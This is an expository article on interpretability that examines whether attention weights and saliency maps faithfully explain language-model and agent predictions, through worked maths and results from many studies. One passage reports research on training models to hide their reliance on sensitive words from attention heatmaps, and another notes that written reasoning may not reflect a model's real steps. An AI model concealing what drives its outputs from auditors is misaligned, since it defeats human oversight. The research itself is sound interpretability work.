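# Attention weights and saliency maps as explanations of language models and interacting agents

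## What attention weights, saliency maps and explanations are

Attention weights and saliency maps give each part of a neural network's input, such as a word in a text or a pixel in an image, a score that researchers use to explain the network's output. Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, compute attention weights as part of producing their output. A saliency map requires an extra calculation, which estimates how much the output would change if a given part of the input changed. Researchers usually present either kind of score as a heatmap, a picture of the input in which a darker colour marks a higher score, and readers commonly take the dark words to be the reason for the output.

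*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used saliency maps to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on an image classifier. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and mentioned as a side benefit that its attention might make models more interpretable (easier for people to understand). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says it is a good intuition that a large weight signals relevance, but warns that it is only an intuition.

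### How a language model arrives at a probability

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for models that write from left to right. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it (512 numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads working in parallel move information between positions, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing numbers, so each token's representation changes gradually. Researchers can decode the intermediate representations to see how a prediction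 develops, a technique that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "logit lens".

After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. That score is the logit. Logits can have any size and either sign, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p(w)=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if the prompt is "Can you stop the dog from" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "barking", 4 for "walking" and 2 for "crying", their probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

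The model writes a sentence one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next. Each token therefore comes from a separate prediction, which can have its own heatmap.

### Two heatmaps of one sentence

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, explains attention with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To compute the next representation of "bank", an attention head compares it with every word in the sentence and turns the comparisons into attention weights. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights used to update one word add up to 1. The head then averages the words' representations using these weights. If "river" has a large weight, it contributes a lot to the new representation of "bank".

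A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another does. For example, the gradient of the logit for the label "negative" with respect to one number in a word's embedding is the change in the logit divided by a tiny change in that number, with everything else held fixed. A large gradient means that a small change in the embedding number would change the logit a lot. In practice, one backward pass through the network computes all the gradients at once. An embedding holds hundreds of numbers, so each word gets hundreds of gradients, which researchers usually combine into a single score per token, for instance by taking the length of the vector they form.

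Now suppose that a transformer has to label "I hate the movie" as positive or negative. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | I | hate | the | movie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights given out by "movie", in one head | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Size of the gradient of the "negative" logit | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the cells are coloured by size, each row becomes a heatmap, with "hate" darkest in both. The two heatmaps look alike, but they are computed differently. The attention row comes from one position in one head. The full map for that head has a row for every token, and a model has many heads. *Dodrio* (2021), a paper on a tool for visualising attention heads, counts 144 in BERT, an older language model, so four tokens yield 144 × 4 × 4 = 2,304 weights. The attention row also does not refer to any output, so its weights are the same whether one asks about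 "negative" or "positive".

The gradient row does depend on the output one picks. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that gradients also cover the whole path from the embeddings to that output. An attention weight belongs to one point along the path, where each position may already contain information from other words.

Li and colleagues drew the gradient heatmap of this sentence for three networks of an older, recurrent type, and "hate" stood out in all three. Uszkoreit shows an attention head in a translation model that connects the pronoun "it" to "animal" in one sentence and to "street" in another. The model also translated both sentences into French correctly, which requires identifying the right noun, and Uszkoreit thought the picture shed some light on how the model identified it. It may, but it shows only one of the eight heads in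 a single layer, and a match between the weights and the translation doesn't establish that the weights produced the translation.

### Three things that people call an explanation

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides explanations into local ones, which concern a single output for a single input, and global ones, which concern how a model works overall. Heatmaps of this kind are local. People who ask for an explanation of a single output can still want quite different things.

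Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know which parts of the input mattered. An attribution answers that question. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines an attribution for text as one score per input position for a single prediction. The scores are signed if the method separates tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. Bastings and Filippova found that papers in the debate over attention often meant attribution by "explanation", whether or not they said so, and that the implied user was a developer inspecting a model. They also concede that per-token scores are an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

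A saliency map can change with the alternative output chosen for comparison, even when the model, its input and its actual output stay the same. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the gap, here "from". That word calls for a verb in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. Yin and Neubig therefore scored each word by its effect on the difference between two outputs. "Dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking". They call this a contrastive explanation, meaning one that explains why the model produced one output instead of another that the questioner names.

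Other people want to know how the model computed the output. Ferrando and colleagues treat this separately from scoring inputs, because the answer consists of parts of the network, such as the head that retrieved a piece of information or the layer that supplied a fact. Each component adds its result to a running sum, so researchers can calculate how much it contributed directly to the logit of the chosen word. They can also intervene by replacing an internal state with the corresponding state from a run on a different text. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, replacing the output of one feed-forward network this way changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Attention weights are part of the computation, so a map of them can be evidence about what a head does even when the map ranks the input words badly. For this reason, Bastings and Filippova defend research into the role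 of attention heads, although they see no good case for using attention to find the important words.

With agents, we also want to explain why an agent took one action rather than another. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe an AI agent as a system that adds memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback to a language model. An agent's policy maps what it has observed so far to the probabilities of its next actions. A language-model agent's observations and actions are largely text, so its policy consists of next-token predictions like those above. A multi-agent system contains several agents whose actions affect what the others observe and how well they do, whether they cooperate, bargain or compete. A strategic reason for an action refers to what other agents believe, want or would do in response.

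Suppose a buying agent reads the message "My final price is 90" and refuses. A heatmap, even a contrastive one for "refuse" against "accept", might highlight "final" and "90". A strategic reason for refusing would be that this seller will probably lower the price afterwards, but no word in the message expresses that prediction. Zhu and colleagues argue in a position paper, without testing the claim, that saliency maps might show which token changed an output but not why the agent chose its strategy. *TriEx* (2026), which proposes a different way to explain agents in games, makes a similar criticism, that methods made for single predictions give little evidence about how a model represents other agents or updates its beliefs over time. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a changed action alters the history on which later decisions depend, so a test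 that follows a single logit can miss the effect on the rest of the game.

The buying agent may also have had no strategic reason. Refusals may tend to follow the words "final price" in the model's training text. We can't tell from the message or the refusal whether anything inside the network corresponds to an estimate of the seller's reply, because that depends on how the model computes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

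An explanation can be convincing but wrong, so *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that shows a heatmap next to each of a model's answers. The system colours random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions, because a sensible-looking heatmap tends to accompany a correct answer. But none of the heatmaps shows how the model reached its answer, since the system picked the words at random. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation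 is faithful. As an example of possible harm, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the model reasoned that way.

Bastings and Filippova describe work by Pruthi and colleagues, who found a way to train models that put little attention on a set of "impermissible" words while demonstrably relying on them. If those words revealed a person's gender, an auditor who trusted the attention heatmap would not notice that the model was using them.

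Li and colleagues found a map that failed on both counts. They gave their simplest recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", and the gradient heatmap emphasised only the second clause. But the network classed the whole sentence as very negative, and it confidently classed the second clause as positive when they tested it alone. The network must have relied on the first clause, which the map left out. The mistake was easy to spot because the map looked odd, but a less conspicuous one would have gone unnoticed.

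For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness: if people already knew how the model reasoned, they would have no need of the explanation. The tests that researchers use instead rest on assumptions, of which Jacovi and Goldberg identify three:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
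- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another.

The last of these assumptions underlies the erasure test, in which a researcher deletes the highest-scoring words and checks whether the output changes, or deletes the lowest-scoring ones and checks that it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse the assumption, and it seems doubtful for language, where "not" and "bad" hardly contribute independently to "not bad". They also don't expect any method to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

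Asking an agent to give its reasons in words doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also questioned whether a model's written reasoning records the steps it actually took or is a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

Checking whether a heatmap answers each of the three questions takes a different experiment. To find out whether certain words mattered, a researcher can delete or replace them. To find out how the model computed its output, the researcher has to intervene inside the network. To find out whether an agent acted for a strategic reason, the researcher can change the other agents' beliefs, goals or abilities and see whether the action changes.

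## What an attention weight measures inside a transformer

Each attention head computes its output using its own learned matrices, and attention weights are an intermediate result of that calculation. The output also depends on numbers that an attention heatmap doesn't show, and some of these can matter more than the weights.

### The calculation in one head

In "I hate the movie", the head's weights for "movie" were 0.10, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.30. At each position $j$, the head receives the token's current representation $x_j$. It multiplies $x_j$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, which are vectors shorter than $x_j$. The head computes its weights from the queries and keys, then uses them to average the values.

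To update "movie", the head takes the query at that position and computes its dot product with the key at every position, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is high when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head then divides by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a key, because dot products of longer lists of numbers tend to be larger. Softmax turns these scaled scores into weights:

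$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Scaled scores of 0, 1.50, 0.41 and 1.10 would produce the four weights for "movie". In a model that generates text from left to right, the sum covers only position $i$ and the positions before it, so "hate" can give weight to "I" but not to "movie".

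Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up, and another learned matrix $W_O$ converts the sum back to the length of the original representation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output in a form that separates the weight from everything else:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x_j)=W_O v_j$$

An attention weight is the share of one transformed vector $f(x_j)$ in one average. The weight is relative, so a token can get 0.9 because its key matches the query well, or because its key matches poorly and all the other keys match even worse.

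### The size and direction of the value vectors

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and their value vectors, once multiplied by $W_O$, have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Length of the value vector | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Length of the contribution | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Token A gets 80% of the attention but contributes about a quarter as much as token B, so a heatmap of the weights would rank them in the wrong order.

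Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether this happens in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on punctuation and on the separator token, which marks the boundary between two pieces of text, although changing the weights on the separator didn't affect the model's predictions. In the new study, the separator's transformed vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of -0.69. The large weights and short vectors largely cancel, so the separator adds little to the head's output. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only -0.06, so the weight is almost no guide to the length of the vector it multiplies. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), whereas the correlation between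 rarity and attention weight was 0.06, or 0.28 without punctuation and special tokens.

Multiplying the weight by the length is an improvement, but length isn't the same as influence either. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, or point in a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, work this out exactly for a small text classifier with a single attention layer followed by a linear layer. With one head, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of token $t$ is

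$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\left[W_V^{\top}w+\frac{w\cdot(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt d}\,W_K^{\top}q\right]$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the final linear layer, $q$ is the query at the position the classifier reads, and $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of all the values. The term with $W_V$ covers the change in what the token contributes. The term with $W_K$ arises because a change in the embedding also changes the token's key, and so the amount of attention it takes from the other tokens. That only makes a difference if the token's value differs from the average.

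The factor $\alpha_t$ in front of the brackets explains why attention maps and gradient maps partly agree. But everything inside the brackets depends on $w$, which an attention map does not include. Lopardo and colleagues derive a similar result for LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long documents, a word's LIME score is roughly proportional to $w\cdot(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_h v_h)$, where $\alpha_h$ and $v_h$ are the weight and value the placeholder would have in the same position. If the token's value has no effect on the final layer's output, so that $w\cdot v_t=0$, then even a large $\alpha_t$ does not affect the LIME score.

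Attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't separate words that raised the output from words that lowered it. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, the attention maps ranked "popular" as the most important word, but no gradient-based or deletion-based method did. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that these other methods capture more useful information than attention. Their algebra shows that the scores measure different things, but it can't show that the gradient or LIME scores are faithful. It also covers only a one-layer model without feed-forward networks or residual connections (the direct paths that carry a representation past a layer), whereas a language model has dozens of layers.

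### Positions and words

At the input to the first layer, the position labelled "river" holds only the embedding of "river" and some information about its place in the sequence. Attention heads then add information from other positions. A large weight from "bank" to "river" in layer 10 is therefore a weight on a mixture of information from "river" and from other positions.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much BERT's 12 layers mix information between positions. They used gradients to measure how sensitive the representation at each position was to every input token, and scaled the results to add up to 100%. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. But a simple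 linear map still identified which token in the sentence a last-layer representation had started from in 93% of cases. So the word labels on a heatmap of a late layer aren't arbitrary, but they leave out most of what shaped the representations at those positions.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output often doesn't determine its weights. If a head's values are single numbers, and three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, then the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Heatmaps of the two sets of weights would look quite different, but the rest of the network would receive the same number. Real value vectors have more entries, so this takes more tokens. In BERT, where they have 64 entries, there are in general infinitely many sets of weights that give a head the same output once a text has more than 65 tokens.

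To fix this, they remove the component of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder "effective attention". In BERT's middle layers, this removes the peak on the separator token, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. Effective attention weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares that add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights as shares.

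The proof means that two sets of attention weights may produce the same output even if their heatmaps look different. I don't think this makes the weights meaningless, since the model did compute one particular set from its queries and keys. Researchers have studied how often different weights give the same output in trained models by permuting the weights or training a model to produce different ones.

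### Why the first token gets so much weight

In most large language models, much of the attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They found them while trying to run models on very long texts, where keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens saves memory. When they did this with Meta's Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) was 5,158. Also keeping the book's first four tokens lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

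Xiao and colleagues trace the effect to softmax. The weights have to add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is a good match. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it.

Removing a token can do a lot of damage even when its content is irrelevant, as the three-token example shows. Token A has a tiny value vector, so it contributes almost nothing itself, but its weight of 0.80 keeps the other tokens' contributions small. If it is removed, softmax rescales the other weights from 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.75 and 0.25, and token B's contribution grows from 0.30 to 1.50. An erasure test on token A would show a large effect, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had used the token's meaning.

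In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) suggest why models learn sinks. Each round of averaging makes the representations at different positions more alike, and over many layers and long texts they could become hard to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. The researchers tested this by changing a single word in a prompt to Google's Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the representations when they removed the start-of-text token that normally serves as the sink.

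The same theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues found both. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that put an average of at least 80% of their weight on the first token was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Small models that they trained on stretches of only 128 tokens had practically no sinks.

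They also looked at one head in Gemma 7B that gives nearly all its weight to an apostrophe if the previous token is one, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start-of-text token the shortest. So the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise, although a heatmap shows a dark cell in both cases.

More recent work suggests that sinks don't all arise in the same way. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2-7B the weight on the first token jumps at around layer 2, together with the length of that token's representation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) had found that the first token's keys and values are nevertheless short, and that its key scores high because of its direction. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2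 to a set of components, but each of them is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. In language models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, sinks move between passes and masking them does little harm, according to work that *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that some researchers see sinks in image models as places that collect and redistribute information about the whole image. A dark first column therefore doesn't prove that a head is idle.

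An analyst could delete that column and rescale the rest, but rescaling can exaggerate small weights. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.98, "river" 0.015 and the remaining words a total of 0.005. After rescaling, "river" has a weight of 0.75, so a head that did almost nothing appears to connect "bank" strongly to "river".

### Residual connections, rollout and flow

Besides attention, information reaches the next layer through the residual connection, which carries forward each position's existing representation, and through the feed-forward network, which adds its own output. An attention map shows neither, so in the example from Ferrando and colleagues, it would miss the feed-forward output whose replacement changed "Italy" to "France".

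Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention from a late layer back to the input words while allowing for residual connections. Both start by averaging the attention matrix $A_\ell$ of each layer over its heads and mixing it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the direct path from each position to itself. Attention rollout then multiplies the results for all the layers:

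$$\hat A_\ell=\tfrac12 A_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

Consider a text of two tokens and a model with two layers. The second token gives the first a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, which the adjustment reduces to 0.3 and 0.1. Two paths lead from the top of the second position back to the first token. The path that crosses to the first position in layer 2 contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, since the first token can only give weight to itself. The path that stays at the second position in layer 2 and crosses in layer 1 contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Rollout adds these to get 0.37, almost twice the raw weight of 0.2 in layer 2.

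Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from the top layer to a given input token. The narrowest pipe on each path limits how much that path can carry, so the two paths carry 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4.

Rollout treats the weights as the proportions in which information moves. This assumes that every head counts equally, that the residual connection always carries exactly half, and that the value vectors and feed-forward networks don't alter the proportions. Flow relaxes the assumption of fixed proportions but still uses only attention weights. The evidence above contradicts several of these assumptions, and Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of the simplifications. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for what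 happens to the model's internal states.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They compared the final-layer scores with gradients and with the effect of blanking out each word. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores only with gradients. The figures are average rank correlations.

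| Final-layer scores compared with | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanking out words (verb number) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients (verb number) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients (sentiment) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The improvement is large on the verb task but very small on sentiment. Raw weights from the verb model's first layer also reached 0.69 in the comparison with blanking out words, about as good as rollout through all six layers. This fits the results on mixing, since each position still holds its own word in the first layer.

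These models could read in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a model that writes from left to right, both methods will favour the early tokens. Sinks make this bias much worse. If every position gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in each layer, the adjusted weight is 0.4, and each layer of rollout reduces the other tokens' combined share to 60% of what it was. After ten layers, that share is 0.6%.

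Rollout also doesn't account for which output is being explained. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a competing method, adapted rollout to a generative model and measured how well it located the answer to a question in a text. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the new method. Although this comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, the weakness is real, because rollout uses only the attention weights and not the model's output probabilities. The paper didn't test attention flow because it required too much computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text twice as long takes 16 times as much.

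### The number of weights

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. When it processes 10,000 tokens, each head computes about 50 million weights, because every position gives a weight to itself and to each earlier position. That makes roughly $2.6\times10^{11}$ weights in a single pass. The last position, where the model predicts the next token, accounts for 51 million of them.

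Nobody can look at every attention weight in a large transformer, so any heatmap of one is a selection or a summary. Lopardo and colleagues point out that averaging over heads and taking the maximum over heads, two common summaries, can give very different explanations. Some researchers instead train a method to learn which heads to combine. In every case, the heatmap depends partly on a choice unrelated to how the model reached its output.

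### Why a head gave a token its weight

Even if an attention weight accurately measured a token's influence, it would not explain why the head gave that token that weight. Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem when they drew graphs of how a model's internal features affect one another. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with something recognisable, such as a name or a correct answer. The researchers find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each internal state down into a few of them. Their earlier graphs took the attention weights as given. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called understanding why models attend where they do "the core remaining problem".

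In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An earlier graph showed that the model had attended to "Sally" and copied it. They say this isn't a useful explanation because it leaves out why the model chose that token over the others.

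Their method uses the fact that the score before softmax is a product of something at the query position and something at the key position. If each representation is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$q_i\cdot k_j\approx\sum_{a,b}s_a\,t_b\,(W_Q u_a)\cdot(W_K u_b)$$

Here $s_a$ is the strength of feature $a$ at the query position, $t_b$ is the strength of feature $b$ at the key position, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the directions that represent them. A large term means that the pair of features drew the head's attention to that token. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in somewhere between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic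 names for aunts.

The model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, where option B was 1945. The earlier graph traced this answer to the letter "B" in the question. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads involved were responding to a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of that option. When they suppressed the feature there and added it to another option, the model's answer changed. An attention map would have highlighted option B, but it could not have shown that the model was treating the option as correct.

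The heads can also make a comparison themselves. When Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is a given colour, such as yellow, one group of heads gave "banana" more weight if the colour was right, and another group did so if it was wrong. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then check it against the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The information about correctness lay largely in *which* heads attended to "banana", so averaging over heads would hide it.

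This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the output changed. But it comes from a handful of prompts, and the method explains scores rather than weights. A token's weight also depends on the scores of all the competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the important negative effects by hand. In the World War II example, they could only partly trace the source of the "correct answer" feature, because the features failed to capture some of the model's activity at that point. Jermyn and colleagues found a further problem with studying heads one at a time. When they forced each attention feature to belong to a single head, their model of the attention layer usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, which suggests that a single operation often involves several heads.

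## Experiments on whether attention explains a prediction

In 2019 several research groups began to test whether attention weights explain predictions. Most used models much simpler than today's language models. A typical model reads a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the words one at a time in both directions. The BiLSTM produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state, which can carry information from any other word in the text. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the model predicts a label from the weighted average of the hidden states. Each text therefore has only one attention heatmap, with no heads or layers to choose between.

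Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the prediction. In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call these requirements consistency and exclusivity.

### Agreement with gradients and deletions

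To test consistency, Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM models on film reviews, news stories, hospital records, questions about a text and several other kinds of data. For each test text, they ranked the words in three ways: by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much deleting the word changed the output. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of words and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. A τ of 0.37 means they agree on 68.5% of pairs, ignoring ties.

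The table gives the average τ for four of the tasks. Where there is a range, it covers the two classes of text.

| | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and deletion | Averaging model: attention and gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB (positive or negative film review) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
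| Diabetes (diagnosis from hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about a news story) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model processes each word separately before its attention layer, so no hidden state contains information from other words. Jain and Wallace suspect this is why it does better. In a BiLSTM, each weight belongs to a hidden state that the whole text may have influenced, but the heatmap displays the weight on a single word. A word in the averaging model can affect the average only in proportion to its own weight, which makes some of the model's high agreement automatic but also makes its weights more informative than a BiLSTM's.

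Kendall's τ can be low even when two methods pick out the same few important words, because most words in a long text hardly matter and the methods may order those words arbitrarily. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion. Those two rankings usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace still allow that attention might agree with the other measures on the top few words.

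A more basic objection to consistency as a test is that measuring one method by its agreement with another assumes that the other is nearly right. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that Neely and colleagues compared a range of attribution methods and found little correlation between them. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients are not the ground truth. A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients can't both be accurate rankings of the words, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

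### Different weights with the same prediction

To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace changed a trained model's attention weights while keeping its hidden states fixed. They first shuffled the weights of each text at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, shuffling made little difference for many texts in which one word had a large weight.

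Jain and Wallace then had an algorithm search for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. For the film review, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting either heatmap as the reason for the prediction is misleading.

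The structure of these models makes such alternatives easy to find. With two possible labels, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big),\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, $\theta$ holds the weights of the output layer, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each position affects the prediction through a single number $s_t$. As in Brunner and colleagues' analysis of a single head, any two sets of weights with the same average of these numbers give the same prediction.

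Shuffling the attention weights often doesn't change the prediction much either. Suppose that four words have $s_t$ values of −5, −4, −5 and −3, and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The predicted probability is 0.009. Swapping the first and last weights only raises it to 0.029, because all four values are negative and so favor the same label.

Bastings and Filippova describe work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that the hidden states in a BiLSTM are often very similar to one another. When they trained a model to keep its hidden states distinct, erasing attention weights changed its decisions more easily. So the hidden state at "was" may well contain information about "waste", in which case the two heatmaps reflect the same evidence at different positions. The attention weights would then accurately describe how the model averages the hidden states, but the word labels on the heatmap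 would be wrong.

The Diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search couldn't find very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in a hospital record are strong signs of the diagnosis, so moving the weight elsewhere loses the evidence.

They also list some limits of the exclusivity test. The attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights itself. A text may also contain several pieces of evidence that are each enough for the prediction, in which case more than one explanation is correct.

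### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but criticized the exclusivity test. They argue first that an experimenter can't replace attention weights at will as if they were "a primitive", because the model computes them with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, so they never showed that any model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that another explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which the model has to combine into a single number, so many different weightings are bound to give the same result.

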